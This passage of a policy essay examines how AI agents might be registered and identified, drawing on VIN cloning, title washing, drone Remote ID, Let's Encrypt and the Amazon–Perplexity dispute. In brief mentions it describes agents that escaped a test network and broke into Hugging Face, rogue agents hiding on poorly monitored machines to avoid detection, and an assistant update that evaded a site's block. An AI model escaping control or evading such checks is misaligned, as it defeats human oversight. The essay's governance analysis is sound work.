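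Clones are usually discovered when the two cars' records contradict each other. Claims Journal (2007) describes a search for *concurrent registrations*, in which one VIN is registered in two places at once. Police may also stop a car whose VIN does not match the vehicle records, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Buyer beware*. Investigators then have to work out which car is stolen.

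States can also check a VIN against the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS), a database that combines their title records. AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle administrators that runs it, gives some states' results for the year to September 2024 in its *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2024 Annual Report*. Connecticut identified 40 clones and Wisconsin five. Michigan started more than 20 inspections, and about half found a cloned or relabelled car. Indiana reported 2,685 clones but added that each match was more likely to be a data-entry error. It also reported the same number of matches for stolen vehicles, so it may have counted the same alerts in both categories.

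Plates are easier to copy than VINs, and some British drivers copy them to avoid fines and congestion charges. In 2024, 10,460 vehicle keepers reported receiving penalties for offences involving other vehicles with their plate number, up from 7,377 in 2020, according to official figures quoted in *VIN cloning* on Kris Yotam's wiki. These people are in much the same position as the travel agency whose signing key a thief has copied.

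The search for concurrent registrations works because a car can be in only one place, so one VIN appearing in Ohio and Florida on the same morning signals a problem. An agent's identifier may appear at a hotel in Lisbon and a shop in Oslo in the same second because its deployer is running two copies. A register could restore part of this check by requiring each copy to have its own key and to number its signed requests. Two different requests with the same key and number would then reveal a clone. However, services would have to compare these numbers through the registry, which would give it a history of each agent's dealings.

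A cloned car also usually differs from the original in some way, such as its mileage or the serial numbers on its parts, but two copies of a program may be identical. It is then more useful to ask who had permission to run each copy, which the deployer's records might show.

Theft is also harder to notice for agents than for cars. NCIC's *Vehicle File* (2026), the police manual for the FBI's national crime database, allows an agency to enter a stolen vehicle once someone has reported the theft. A car's owner can see that the car is missing and report it, but if someone copies an agent's key, the deployer still has the original and may not learn of the theft until complaints arrive.

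### Washed titles

When an insurer writes off a car, the state can add a *brand* to its title, such as "salvage" or "junk". A seller can *wash* the title by moving the car to a state that issues a new title without the brand. The buyer then pays the price of a sound car for one that may be unsafe.

NMVTIS, which goes back to a 1992 law against car theft, lets states check the brands recorded by other states before issuing a new title. It covers 99% of US title data, with 680 million current titles and 219 million brands, although Hawaii does not yet take part. States define brands differently, so the system translates them into a standard set of more than 60. Scrapyards and insurers must also report to it. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Report VINs to NMVTIS* (2019), this duty applies to anyone who handles five or more junk, salvage or written-off vehicles a year.

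In the year to September 2024, Indiana restored 55,819 brands that were missing from title documents, and Texas restored 23,761. The Texas figures show where the brands had gone:

| What had happened in Texas | Brands restored |
|---|---|
| A clerk overlooked a brand printed on the old title | 18,916 |
| A title from another state lacked the brand | 2,617 |
| An earlier Texas title needed rebranding | 1,316 |
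| The owner had no title, and the brand was missed in a special procedure | 478 |
| The odometer brand was missing | 434 |

Clerks' mistakes account for 80% of the total. Titles from other states, the route used for title washing, account for another 11%, though some of those were probably mistakes too. Honest errors may therefore lose more of an agent's history than fraud does, so an agent register should copy that history into a new record automatically.

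These are the states' own counts of what they caught, so they do not show how many washed titles got through. The database also has gaps, and Wisconsin still receives titles with a salvage brand that NMVTIS lacks. State records drift from the national copy over time, and AAMVA wants every state to reconcile the two every 12 to 18 months. States completed nine of these updates that year. At that pace, updating all 50 participants would take more than five years.

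In a trial that began in June 2024, Texas's computers check NMVTIS before a car dealer can issue a temporary permit. The dealer is meant to see only a signal, such as a red or green light, and not the vehicle's history. By the time of the report, the state had run 3.13 million checks and blocked 19,002 permits, or about 0.6%. A shop could check an AI agent in the same way. The cost need not be prohibitive, since NMVTIS spent $11.7 million that year, less than two cents for each current title.

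Deployers could also hide an agent's past incidents if several registrars kept separate records. Deployer B might register the agent with a second registrar that had no record of them. A shared database would prevent this only if the agent kept its identifier. A car seller cannot easily give a car a new VIN, but B can delete an agent and start an identical one under a new identifier within seconds. The registry therefore also needs to file incidents under the deployer and the exact version of the model, which are harder to replace.

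A crushed car never returns to the road, but a cloner can use its VIN if nobody has recorded the destruction. Scrapyards and insurers reported 16.9 million records to NMVTIS that year, but 38% did not yet give the vehicle's final fate. An agent can be restored from a backup after its deployer shuts it down, so "retired" in an agent register could only mean that the agent is not running now.

### Repaired, rebuilt and home-built vehicles

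A vehicle keeps its VIN through ordinary repairs and many larger changes. Under the federal rule in J. J. Keller's *General requirements* (2025), a company that alters a finished vehicle before its first sale uses the original manufacturer's number. When several companies build a vehicle in stages, the maker of the incomplete vehicle assigns the VIN. An ambulance built on another company's van chassis therefore has the chassis maker's VIN, and the company that finished it adds a label with its own name. An agent's registry entry could likewise name more than one company.

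A car that an insurer has written off normally keeps its VIN as well. The owner repairs it, the state inspects it, and the new title has a brand such as "rebuilt". A buyer can then see that it is the same car and that someone has rebuilt it. A fine-tuned model resembles a rebuilt car, except that the original model still exists and needs its own entry.

A car built at home from a kit or spare parts has no manufacturer to assign it a number, so in the United States the state usually inspects the car, assigns a VIN and has it attached. States can do the same when someone has removed or destroyed the original number. Rules vary by state, but inspectors commonly ask for receipts for the main parts, because a new VIN would otherwise make it easy to hide stolen ones. The national crime database, NCIC, helps detect stolen parts and ownership papers because it accepts entries for both, provided the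 parts have serial numbers. Since April 2024, Nebraska has required title applications to include a statement that the vehicle was inspected and its VIN checked against theft or title records.

A registrar could treat a home-made agent similarly, by assigning an identifier after its owner lists the model, the software around it and the tools it can use. The inspection would go out of date much sooner, because an owner can replace an agent's model a minute later, while replacing a car's chassis takes days and leaves marks. A list of parts would also show less about theft, because copying a model leaves the original in place and may be legal.

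### Do recalls reach the owners?

When a manufacturer finds a dangerous fault, it can work out which VINs are affected, but the first buyers may have sold their cars. It therefore uses state registration records to find and write to the current owners. The share of recalled cars that get repaired is a rough measure of how well this works.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a completion rate of 69% for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, which the road-safety agency NHTSA reported in 2021. The company Recall Masters found that completion eventually levels off at between 75% and 87%, according to Digital Dealer's *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (2026). Part of the difference may come from timing, because NHTSA's *2025 annual recall completion rates* covers only the first eight quarters of each recall, and owners can still get the repair years later.

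An owner may miss a recall repair because the register had a wrong address, because they ignored the letter, or because the garage had no parts. Manufacturers' quarterly reports list owners they could not reach in a separate column, according to AI Analytics' *NHTSA quarterly recall completion reports (73,643 manufacturer fix-rate snapshots)*, and that column is a better test of a register than the repair rate. GAO's recommendation that NHTSA plan regular research into what influences repairs is still open. An agent register should count undelivered warnings separately from those the deployer received and ignored, because the first problem calls for better contact details and the second for penalties.

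Carmakers' software problems led to 119 recalls covering 8.19 million vehicles in 2025. Recalling an agent can be much easier than recalling a car. If deployer B hosts every copy, it can replace the faulty version overnight without asking Maria to do anything. But a developer that has released open weights has no list of owners to notify. A faulty model also doesn't wear out as an unrepaired car eventually does, so it will still work just as well in ten years.

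### Drones that broadcast an identifier

Drones resemble agents more closely than cars do, because many are cheap, their operators may be hard to find, and hobbyists build their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required most operators to comply with a system called Remote ID since September 2023, although it delayed strict enforcement for six months. GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes three ways to comply: flying a drone with a built-in transmitter, adding a separate module, or flying without either in an area the FAA has approved.

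The transmitter sends the drone's identifier, position, altitude and speed by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A built-in transmitter also sends the operator's position, while a module sends the takeoff location instead. People nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the FAA and agencies it authorises can look up the owner. Like a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, the broadcast hides the owner's name from the public, but a stranger can use it to find the operator. An agent's identifier does not need to reveal its user's location.

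A home-built drone doesn't need a built-in transmitter, because the rule exempts drones that individuals build for education or recreation from its production standards. The builder can instead add a module or fly in an approved area. Very light drones flown for fun are exempt from both registration and Remote ID. An agent register could offer something like the module, a free program that signs requests for any home-made agent. An approved flying field is harder to copy, because the closest equivalent is a closed test network, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from one.

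Remote ID adoption was slow. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, reported in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) that 50% of commercial drone registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025. The researchers think that registrations lag behind the equipment people have, so these shares may be too low. Neither figure includes unregistered drones.

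The researchers also placed receivers near airports and in several towns. About 14% of the activity they detected was above the general height limit of 400 feet. Some of those operators may have had permission, but a drone that identifies itself may still break the rules. In February 2024 the receivers in Indianapolis picked up a small drone that hit an 811-foot office tower about 658 feet up and fell to the ground. The researchers got its serial number, model and path from the signal. They suspected that it had been flying home automatically but could not tell what had caused the accident. Investigators looking into an accident involving an AI agent would likewise need its logs as well as its identifier.

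The state, local and tribal police forces that GAO contacted for its audit knew little about Remote ID. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for the owner's details, and a reply typically took up to 48 hours. Most drone flights last less than 35 minutes, so the flight could be over long before the reply arrived. All seven police agencies in the audit said that such a delay would significantly slow their response, though the sample was small and not representative.

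By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registrations directly, and in March it showed police at a national conference how to use an application for this. But GAO reports that the Justice Department chose not to take part and has no direct access. GAO also reports that its recommendation for a Homeland Security app remains open. An agent register would need a lookup service, and people trained to use it, from the day registration became compulsory.

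Receivers can detect a drone from about ten miles away at most, and the United States has no single network that combines their data. An agent's identifier would arrive with its request, however far away the agent was. But an agent's deployer may be on another continent, while a drone's operator is usually close enough for a police officer to reach on foot.

Police can also look for drones that send no identifier. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the Justice Department concluded that detecting drones by sound, cameras, infrared, radar and radio signals does not, with a few exceptions, violate federal surveillance laws. The law had been unclear until then, although the FAA had published the Remote ID rule almost six years earlier. A website operator who analyses traffic to spot unregistered agents could face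 similar doubts about privacy law, which would be better settled before the register opens. The Justice Department's opinion does not approve ways of bringing a drone down. For that, police need accreditation and training on an FBI course that has few places. Stopping an agent takes less equipment, if someone can reach its deployer or hosting company.

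## How could registration reach agents that people run themselves?

Jonas downloads the open-weight model Y, installs a free agent framework on his home computer, and tells the agent to find cheap printer ink and order it. No company has to approve the agent or know it exists. Y's developer can't track the weights once he has downloaded them, and there is no deployer between Jonas and the shops. Registering would take him some time and mean giving up some privacy, and at present he would get almost nothing in return. Chan and colleagues call this *decentralised* deployment, a term that also covers people who run agents on rented hardware.

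A law could require Jonas to register, but officials would struggle to find people who ignored it. But his agent depends on services from companies, and any of them could ask for a registration before serving it.

| Who asks | What it can observe | Agents it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Requests, accounts and behaviour on its pages | Those that pass for people | Detection software, and people wrongly taken for agents |
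| Payment network | Card, merchant, amount and any agent credential | Those that buy nothing, type in the owner's ordinary card number or pay in cryptocurrency | Vetting agents and adapting checkouts |
| Telephone or messaging service | Account, recipients, and volume of calls or messages | Those that make a few calls from the owner's own account | Checks on all automated callers, including a dentist's reminder service |
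| Cloud host | Customer's account, payments and use of machines | Those on home computers or hijacked machines | Identity checks, and pressure to inspect customers' work |
| Model-sharing platform | Which account downloaded which weights | Those that run on copies from elsewhere | Barriers for people who only want to study a model |

Model-sharing platforms are the weakest of these points. A platform could ask Jonas for his name before he downloads Y, but he could then pass the file to a friend, and neither the platform nor the developer would see what the friend did with it. Lineage tests cannot distinguish between people who hold copies of the same file.

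Cloud hosts have more power because they can switch an agent off. Hadfield and colleagues list activities for which an agent might have to show more than an identifier, including renting AI chips, opening bank accounts and synthesising biological materials. But a host cannot tell from a customer's account whether a rented machine is running an agent or a weather simulation, and many smaller models run well enough on a home computer.

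Chan and colleagues argue that services that reach people deserve particular attention, because an agent that can persuade people to act for it can do much more than its own tools allow. These services include crowdwork platforms, where an agent could hire people for small jobs. The companies already have accounts for their customers, so adding a registration field would take little work. The check would mostly catch bulk callers, since an agent making ten calls a day from Jonas's own number would be hard to tell apart from Jonas.

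Most agents spend their time on websites. Chan and colleagues suggest that a site offer registered agents a *plugin*, an interface made for software, which can be faster and more reliable than clicking through pages. But anyone can write a plugin that does not ask for an identifier, so the site would also have to restrict agents that use the ordinary pages. It could do this with CAPTCHAs, tests meant to distinguish people from software. A visitor that failed would have to show an identifier or accept slower service, and a registered agent could skip the test. Software keeps getting better at passing these tests, so Chan and colleagues regard them as a stopgap.

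*How to Count AIs* estimates that checking an identifier against a registry of public keys would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Finding the agents that show no identifier takes far more work.

### How many agents identify themselves?

Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare reported that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. The first figure also covers older kinds of software, such as search engine crawlers. Hadfield and colleagues quote the second without a starting level, so it doesn't show what share of traffic comes from agents. Agents that pass for people are presumably missing from both figures.

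Cloudflare began listing *signed agents* in August 2025. These agents act on a user's instructions and sign their requests with the protocol that Meunier and Major are drafting. Website owners can set rules for them as a group. The first four were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and two services that run browsers for other companies' agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The list shows that signing works in commercial products, but a company has an incentive to sign that Jonas lacks, because its customers complain when websites block its agent.

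The card networks have built their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers and verifies agents before they can pay. It gives each agent a token in place of the card number, so the bank can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay.

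Both networks have a commercial reason to make this work. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG, cited by Hadfield and colleagues, 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category. But the schemes suit companies that offer agents to many customers. Jonas can bypass them by saving his card number in a file and having the agent enter it at the checkout. The payment will reach the network as an ordinary online purchase.

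### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Websites can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. This is at the centre of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing* (2026). An agent can identify itself in its *user-agent string*, the line of text a browser sends to a website to identify itself. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon says it needs this information to ensure that agents pose no risk to its customers.

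Comet's assistant did not announce itself in this way. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon blocked the assistant.

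Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. The appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the federal law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission. He reasoned that the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, because the assistant is a tool and Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

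The ruling applies only to the facts before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and it does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers cannot count on these hacking laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

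The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The case is back in the district court.

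Smith's reasoning fits Jonas even better than it fits a Comet user, because no outside company directs his agent. If the agent breaks Amazon's terms, Amazon can act against Jonas, whose account it already has, but it has to notice the agent first. Amazon's engineers spent many hours on tools to detect and block Comet, one product from a known company, and few shops could do the same for thousands of home-made agents.

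Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see users' passwords. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, welcomed Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent, and plans to block Google* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents next.

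Security may not be Amazon's only concern. It has sold its own AI agents since 2025, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. A rule that agents must identify themselves can both protect customers and keep out competitors.

### Free registration on the model of Let's Encrypt

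Website owners once had much the same reasons as Jonas to do nothing. To encrypt visitors' connections, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that ties its domain name to a public key. Certificates used to cost money and take some skill to install. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made them free and automatic:

1. A program on the web server creates a pair of keys and asks for a certificate for, say, example.org.
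2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string.
3. The program places the string at a set address on example.org, or in the domain's public settings.
4. Let's Encrypt looks for the string there. If it finds it, the applicant must control the domain, and Let's Encrypt signs the certificate.
5. The program renews the certificate before it expires, usually after 90 days, without the owner doing anything.

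Browser makers pressured websites to encrypt their pages. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Mozilla found that the encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox rose from 46% to 67% during 2017 and to 77% by the end of 2018.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the warnings. Encryption was already spreading before 2017, and Google's search engine had favoured encrypted sites since 2014. Chan and colleagues attribute the spread to awareness of the security benefits and pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. The free certificates probably mattered as much as the warnings, because the warnings would have done little if certificates had been too expensive for site owners.

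Chan and colleagues suggest a similar service for agents, built into the software that people use to run them. When Jonas first starts his agent, the software could create a key pair, send the public key to a registrar, and sign a random string to prove that it holds the private key. Jonas would confirm an email address. The registrar would then issue an identifier valid for 90 days, and the software would renew it for as long as the address worked.

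This would take him a minute or two. It would let shops recognise his agent when it returned and reach someone if it went wrong, but it would not establish who Jonas is. Let's Encrypt has the same limitation, since a phishing site can get a certificate as easily as a bank can. Agent registration would also be easier to abuse, because domain names cost a little money while keys and email addresses are practically free. One person could register ten thousand agents in an afternoon unless the registrar limited registrations by something scarcer, such as a phone number or a payment card.

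### Would the same incentives work for agents?

A simple model shows when declaring an agent pays off. Suppose *r* shops serve people and registered agents but turn away unregistered ones, and *b* shops turn away all agents. A shop recognises an undeclared agent with probability *d*, and otherwise takes it for a person. (Shops that don't care can be left out, because they serve the agent either way.)

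- A declared agent can buy from *r* shops.
- An undeclared agent can buy, on average, from (1 − *d*) × (*r* + *b*) shops.

The declared agent therefore has more shops to choose from than an undeclared one only if *d* is greater than *b* / (*r* + *b*). If 10 shops welcome registered agents and 15 refuse all agents, shops would have to recognise more than 60% of undeclared agents for a declared agent to have more choice. With 20 welcoming shops and five that refuse, the threshold would be 20%.

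For web encryption, both conditions were as favourable as possible. A browser can always tell whether a connection is encrypted, so *d* was 1, and no browser turned a site away for having a certificate, so *b* was 0. A few browser makers could also warn nearly everybody at once. For agents, the sites counted in *b* include one of the world's largest shops. Basic tools also detect agents poorly, as the FP-Agent experiments found with Cloudflare's free controls.

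Jonas could also register his agent but show the identifier only where it helps. The *r* shops would then welcome the agent, and he could still try the others without identifying it. Free registration might therefore spread widely while many agents still showed no identifier at the sites that most want to identify them, so a complaint from one of those sites would contain no identifier to look up.

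Another difference is that an encrypted connection protects a site's own customers, while an agent's identifier mainly protects strangers who deal with it. Jonas therefore needs a reward of his own, such as fewer CAPTCHAs, higher limits or access to a better interface. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would create one by requiring large platforms to give their users' agents access in return for registration. This would reduce *b* where it matters most. But the bill would require people who run their own agents to register as providers, and many would probably not bother unless the Federal Trade Commission made that as easy as getting a certificate.

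Chan and colleagues expect that people's own AI assistants may one day check identifiers and refuse risky dealings, much as browsers refuse sites with invalid certificates. But they admit it is unclear what information would justify a refusal. A browser applies a clear technical rule, while an assistant would have to judge whether an old incident or a missing safety test matters for a particular deal.

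### Agents with no willing principal

Jonas would at least answer an email about his agent, but other agents may have nobody who will. A criminal may deny running one, or an owner may forget one that keeps running on a prepaid server. Hadfield and colleagues also consider agents that act for no human and run themselves on poorly monitored machines to avoid detection.

None of these would register voluntarily, so registration would depend on whether they can get what they need without it. *How to Count AIs* compares stolen weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until somebody runs them. Running them takes computing power, and the paper expects sellers of computing power to prefer registered buyers. That preference seems weak when the customer pays in advance, because the seller then has little need for an enforceable contract. Legally requiring hosts to identify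 large customers would be more dependable, though it would not help against hijacked machines.

Such agents also need money. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of transactions agents can make and freezing accounts known to belong to rogue agents. They warn that very strict rules could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which generally lack identity checks and ways to reverse a payment. They think extending banks' identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do evenly. They would rather start by having developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it.

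With open weights, that training is only a default that someone with bad intentions can remove by fine-tuning, and an agent that escapes may already be running on an altered model. The training could still be useful, because most people who download a model never change it, and the refusal would stop an agent like Jonas's from making such payments by accident.

Registration can help people notice an abandoned agent, though they can't use it to find an owner for the agent. If nearly all legitimate agents that move large sums are registered, a bank has good reason to hold a transfer from an unregistered one. But a lack of registration is useless as a warning sign on a shopping site where hardly any agents are registered.

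### What should unregistered agents be allowed to do?

If services refused unregistered agents, the burden would fall mainly on honest people. Jonas might have to give up his own agent and rent one from a large company, which would see all his errands. A scammer could use a stolen identifier or move to one of the many services that don't check registration. A registered agent could also buy something and hand it to the scammer's unregistered one, which Chan and colleagues compare to adults buying alcohol for minors. The registered agent would risk damage to its own record, but the transfer is very hard to detect.

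Requiring people to prove that they are human would also burden those who do not use agents, some more than others. For example, a blind person who navigates with a keyboard and a screen reader does not move a pointer across the page, so detection software might mistake them for an agent.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that agents without identifiers keep access to services, perhaps with a limit on how fast they can work. If a shop allowed an agent one request every two seconds, Jonas's agent could still compare ink prices with little delay, but copying a catalogue of a million pages would take 23 days. An operator with a thousand network addresses could copy the same catalogue in 33 minutes, so a shop also needs to cap total unregistered traffic during busy periods. Honest unregistered agents would still have to share that limited capacity with the copier.

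Speed limits make sense for reading public pages, comparing prices and asking questions, where a single agent can do little harm and its operator can easily evade a stricter rule. They don't stop a single large fraudulent transfer. Hadfield and colleagues draw the line for identification as societies already do for people, who can pay cash without it but need it to open a bank account. Banks and large cloud hosts already know most of their customers, so recording which agent acts for a customer would add fairly little work. A small forum would have to build such a system from nothing, and a speed limit and a moderator could handle most of the problems it would reveal.
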